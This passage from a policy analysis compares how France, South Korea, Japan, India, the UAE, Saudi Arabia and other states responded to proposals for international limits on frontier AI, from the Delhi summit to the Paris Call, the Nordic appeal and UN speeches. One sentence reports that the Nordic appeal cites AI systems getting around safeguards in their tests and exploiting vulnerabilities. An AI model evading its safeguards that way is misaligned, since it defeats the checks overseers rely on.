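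Of the six, Japan comes closest to this position. Its finance minister worried about the release of a dangerous model and asked for good treatment, but did not demand equality. South Korea, by contrast, responded to exclusion by funding a frontier project. It was already dissatisfied with its contest for other reasons, so the order probably strengthened a plan that was already forming. A cap set above what that project could achieve might still suit South Korea, but it is clearly more willing to pay for a domestic model than it was before.

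France both spent money and talked of rules, and the spending is firmer evidence. Macron wanted common standards among democracies, which are quite different from a cap on what they may build. India's officials settled for a reserve model, which suggests that they would value guaranteed access highly. India's history with the nuclear treaty suggests that they would examine the guarantee closely. The UAE gets its access by dealing with Washington directly, so a treaty offers it less than it offers Saudi Arabia, which still needs a licence for each large purchase. Neither Gulf state has responded to the order by showing a preference for a cap.

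The order also allows a partial test of the theory that dependent states follow their patron, because Washington had become much more worried about frontier models within a few months while the six states' positions in the technical race had hardly changed. Japan followed the American shift. South Korea, which depends just as much on American protection, decided to rely less on Washington. France, which should have shifted least under this theory, adopted the American concern about dangerous models within five days, while objecting to its own exclusion.

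## What the six have said and signed since Paris, compared with other states

In June 2026 the six governments were reacting to a loss. Since Paris they have also had several chances to say what rules they want for frontier AI, at a summit in Delhi, at the United Nations, and in two joint appeals in the autumn of 2026.

### Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the fourth summit in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). According to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), India widened the series' focus from frontier risks to economic and social development, though France had already done much of that a year earlier. The summit's seven themes were skills, social access, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, shared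 AI resources and economic growth.

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as endorsing the New Delhi Declaration, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. All six states endorsed it, as did the United States, China, Britain, Canada, Russia and Iran. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not use the word "risk". On security, the declaration recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared collection of tools, tests and good practices. It does not mention the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul to identify.

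AI companies also made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which are voluntary promises about data on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

Saudi Arabia, the United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement but endorsed the one in Delhi. They could do so without changing their minds about limits, because the Delhi text commits nobody to anything. The United States could both endorse it in February and reject international control of AI in September. The six states' signatures are therefore very weak evidence of what they think about a cap.

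One passage in the declaration bears on the lock-in argument. It calls for affordable AI resources that would allow "all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI". A freeze would contradict that aim, whereas a reporting threshold or a high common cap would not. But Washington and Beijing both endorsed this goal, and it is too vague to commit India to a position on any of these limits.

Macron argued in his Delhi speech against dependence on the United States and China. He said that "hegemony from any quarter is not a fatality", meaning that it is not inevitable (Digital Watch, *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron*, 2026). Patel reads the speech as rejecting a world run by two technology powers (*Macron rejects US-China AI duopoly, urges global cooperation instead*, 2026). Macron praised India for choosing small models that run on a phone and Europe for backing large ones such as Mistral's. He also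 denied that Europe was "blindly focused on regulation".

Macron's remarks in Delhi clearly show France's fear that the current order in AI will become fixed, but the cause of that fear had changed since 2024. The French AI commission suspected that year that safety rules would protect the leaders. Macron pointed instead to Stargate, DeepSeek and the growth of the big technology companies.

### France from Evian to the Paris Call

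Four months later, as he closed the G7 summit at Evian, Macron called for common standards among democracies. "No one can any longer ignore the impact of AI on our democracies," he said, according to DPA's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026). His proposal dealt more with who may use the strongest models than with how capable they may become.

He spoke about AI at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models, and to be able to audit the models it uses, "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". He said that a race to develop frontier models was already under way and that France intended to take part.

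France launched the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) on 9 November. It opens by affirming a shared interest in advanced AI that is safe, useful and "widely available to all". According to Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026), governments, researchers and companies promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Finland joined, and Canada's government published the text as a joint declaration (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

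OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed and promised shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the call lacks enforcement power. Mistral's case supports the objection, because the company had published the weights of Large 4 eleven days before signing, which put that model beyond the reach of any shutdown mechanism.

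Even so, France's position had changed a great deal in 21 months. In February 2025 it had left frontier risk off the main programme of its summit, and now it was asking governments and companies to test for that risk. The June order and the hacking abilities of the newest models are better explanations for the change than France's distance from the frontier. That distance cannot explain it, because Mistral had just released its strongest model and, according to the lock-in argument, a state whose chances are improving should become warier of safety rules. But testing and warning do not stop anyone from training a larger model, so France gave up nothing that it should want to defend according to that argument.

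### Stronger demands from states without frontier models

Seven weeks earlier, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had asked for more than this. Their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cites recent cases of AI systems getting around the safeguards in their tests and exploiting vulnerabilities. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reports 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, including those of Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands.

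By the next day the appeal had the support of 21 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they wanted mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. Mandatory testing would need a law and somebody to enforce it, whereas the Paris Call relies on promises. The comparison below does not establish whether any of the six joined the Nordic appeal, so it does not count the appeal for or against them.

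Barbados and the United Nations held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that a Finnish minister saw the summit as heeding the Nordic appeal.

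The summit's final document instead called for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of chips, and Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. These demands are compatible with a cap on frontier AI. A regional pool in the Caribbean would be far too small to reach the compute levels at which most proposed limits begin, so Barbados could still have its chips under a cap. The choice is harder for South Korea, which is buying 10,000 chips to approach the frontier.

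### Replies at the United Nations

During the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

President Trump rejected international limits most bluntly. He dismissed any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and said his government would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", according to China Daily. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea talked mainly about the danger that AI would deepen inequality, and offered to host a global AI hub to work on problems such as health and food security. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused technology companies of racing without ethical boundaries and bypassing the UN's scientific panel on AI.

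The General Assembly had created that panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025, so none of the six blocked them. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, says the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the dialogue gives each of them a voice (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Neither body can restrict what anyone builds, so a government could accept both and still oppose a cap.

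Some American frontier developers wanted more international cooperation on AI than Trump did. The day after his speech, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei briefed a high-level Security Council meeting. Altman asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed starting with narrow bans that every country could support, such as one on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify each other's compliance.

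Bans of this kind are usually called red lines. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Its supporters include more than 300 prominent figures, 11 former heads of state and ministers, and over 90 organisations. Because they are individuals and organisations, their support is not evidence of where the six governments stand. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, has also asked for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

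Guterres's position on a pause is close to that of many followers' advisers. He warned that voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not solve the problem (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)), but he left room for a slowdown that inspectors could check. Trump's speech amounts to a refusal. Macron's remark that France would join the race also suggests opposition to a pause, though a country can race and still accept a rule that stops everyone. The views of the other five on a pause remain unclear. Lee's speech about inequality, for example, doesn't show what South Korea would do.

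The United States and China have since begun talking to each other. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

The effect of such guardrails on the six depends on their content. Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that some restraints can last between countries that distrust each other because they help a country whatever its rival does. His examples are a rule that a human must authorise lethal force and a direct line for crises. Guardrails like these would not affect Noetra, Mistral or the South Korean project. A pause is different because each side loses if the other cheats. If the United States and China nevertheless agreed to slow their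 own training, the six would have reason to object only if the two tried to impose the same limit on everyone else.

### What governments have put into rules

Written rules are somewhat better evidence of a state's stance than speeches. The most detailed survey of these rules is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, published in August 2026 by Josephine Schwab and colleagues. It covers France, India, Japan, South Korea and the UAE, but not Saudi Arabia, the United States or China.

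The researchers chose jurisdictions that are influential in AI but host no frontier developer, and drew them from nine regional groups. They read laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills published by 30 July 2026, and looked for provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They left out defence, national security and companies' voluntary commitments.

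The survey also records where researchers found no provisions. They marked an area as a "confirmed absence" if a researcher had searched every class of official source and an outside expert could not name anything missing. If the search was incomplete, they left the area as uncertain. This distinguishes a country without a rule from a country that nobody has checked, although a better search could still overturn a result. The survey contains 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences.

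Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22 per cent) are in binding law, and the European Union and Brazil account for more than half of those. Six of the 136 provisions on testing are binding, and the most common arrangement lets developers or users of AI test their own systems. Half of the twenty jurisdictions have no rule of their own that requires serious incidents to be reported.

| State | Provisions | Binding | Binding duty on model developers |
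|---|---|---|---|
| France | fewer than 15 of its own | none of its own | yes, through EU law |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 | yes, to assess and manage risks |
| Japan | 25 | 0 | no |
| India | 20 | 1 | no |
| UAE | 32 | 2, both in a Dubai financial zone | no |

The study's summary says that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to test their models, but its detailed findings count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as such a requirement. Under that article, companies must try to have high-impact AI certified in advance, so the inconsistency is probably over whether a duty to seek certification counts as a testing requirement. Either way, South Korea is the only one of the five with binding duties for model developers in its own national law.

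The UAE has the most provisions of the five and the most that resemble red lines. The survey found 127 prohibitions, of which 24 target what an AI system can do rather than how somebody uses it or what harm results, and ten of those 24 are Emirati. One set of ethics principles, for instance, rules out AI that hurts or deceives people autonomously. These texts mostly say what "should" happen and carry no penalty, which fits the UAE's habit of endorsing safety principles that place no burden on it. No prohibition in any jurisdiction specifies how capable a model must be before the ban applies, which a capability cap would have to do.

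One pattern in the study seems to support the lock-in argument. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted the most demanding duties for model developers, while countries with larger AI industries tend to prefer voluntary measures. Schwab and colleagues raise this as a question for further research. Strict rules burden few domestic companies in a country without an AI industry, so the same pattern would appear if governments simply wanted to spare their own companies paperwork. None of the four bills had passed by the end of July 2026. The sample also includes no leaders, so it cannot show whether followers object more than leaders do.

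A measure's legal form can also misrepresent the pressure it puts on companies. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan's zero in the table therefore understates the pressure on Japanese companies, though probably not the pressure on American ones.

### Thirteen states on one scale

The comparison below places each state on a scale with four steps, using its record since the Paris summit:

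- opposes limits: the government has publicly rejected international rules that would restrain frontier AI
- accepts reporting duties: it asks developers of strong models to test them or report on them, by law, in a bill or by agreement
- accepts red lines: it wants to rule out some capability or outcome for everyone, with outsiders checking
- asks for a cap: it wants a binding limit on the compute or general capability of models

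The table lists each state at the highest step it has reached, unless it has rejected limits outright. The United States is therefore listed as rejecting limits, even though it also has a voluntary arrangement to see new models before their release. States that have neither taken any of the steps nor rejected limits are listed as "no clear position". The second column follows the compute and capability rankings given earlier. Reliance on Washington is high where a state depends on American military protection or on special American licences for chips.

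| State | Distance from frontier | Reliance on Washington | Stance | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | leader | – | opposes limits | Trump's UN speech |
| China | leader | low | accepts reporting duties | public chatbots must register with the authorities |
| France | close follower | lower | accepts reporting duties | EU AI Act, Paris Call |
| South Korea | close follower | high | accepts reporting duties | AI Basic Act |
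| UAE | close follower | high | no clear position | advisory ethics principles |
| Britain | close peer | high | accepts reporting duties | state institute tests models by agreement |
| Canada | close peer | high | accepts reporting duties | Paris Call |
| Japan | distant follower | high | accepts reporting duties | voluntary Hiroshima reporting system |
| India | distant follower | lower | no clear position | guidelines based on voluntary commitments |
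| Saudi Arabia | distant follower | high | no clear position | Delhi declaration |
| Finland | no frontier program | high | accepts red lines | Nordic appeal |
| Norway | no frontier program | high | accepts red lines | Nordic appeal |
| Kenya | no frontier program | lower | accepts reporting duties | draft AI law |

Some of these codes are debatable. Finland and Norway asked for mandatory testing and human control but did not specify what a model must never be able to do, so coding them as "accepts red lines" is generous. Trump talked of guardrails in November, so the American code may already be out of date. India's guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents, but none of the five Indian incident-reporting provisions in Schwab and colleagues' survey applies to a model developer.

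No state in the table asks for a cap, which is the top step of the scale. Most of the positions on record concern much milder rules.

### Distance, dependence, hosting or EU membership

France and South Korea both accept more limits than the United States does, though they should be the most hostile if fear of lock-in decided these positions. The table fits the rival theory, that objections rise with capability, somewhat better, since the strongest AI power opposes limits and two countries without a frontier program want the most. China is an exception, because it is a leader but is on the same step as Japan and Kenya. The three followers with no clear position also weaken the pattern, because they could belong on almost any step.

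The table also shows little variation. Of the ten states with a clear position, seven are on the same step, so any pattern depends on the United States, Finland and Norway. If the ten positions were shuffled at random, both "red lines" codes would land on countries without a frontier program about one time in fifteen. That figure is not good evidence of a link between lacking a program and supporting red lines, because Finland and Norway were included for writing an appeal, not chosen at random. South Africa, which also has no frontier program, had no relevant rule in Schwab and colleagues' survey and did not endorse the Delhi declaration.

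Dependence on Washington explains these positions less well than distance does. Finland and Norway rely on the United States for their defence, yet they published their appeal the day before Trump rejected international control. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Canada also accept more limits than Washington does. Dependence fits only the behaviour of the two Gulf states, which have avoided taking a position that could annoy their chip supplier. India has no clear position either, though it relies on Washington much less.

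Hosting a summit in this series explains almost none of the difference between states' positions. Britain, South Korea and France have hosted and accept reporting duties. Japan and Canada accept them too, though neither has hosted. India has hosted and has no clear position. A host's influence on the agenda is easier to see than any effect of hosting on its later policy.

EU membership is the best guide to whether a state's developers face binding duties, but a poor guide to what its government wants. France opposed those duties in 2023, and its developers face them only because the EU adopted them. Finland and Norway signed the same appeal, although only Finland is a member.

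Distance is therefore the best of the four explanations, but only by a small margin, and mainly because it separates countries that build large models from those that do not. Changes within a country are more revealing than differences between countries. The United States turned against international limits after an election, while France moved toward them under the same president as Mistral was improving. In both cases, politics and events changed the government's position while the country's rank hardly changed.

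Guterres wants governments to develop a common framework for managing AI risk within a year of the Bridgetown summit. So far the six have mostly had to respond to appeals and declarations that would not restrict their own programs. A negotiation over binding terms would reveal much more about what they object to.
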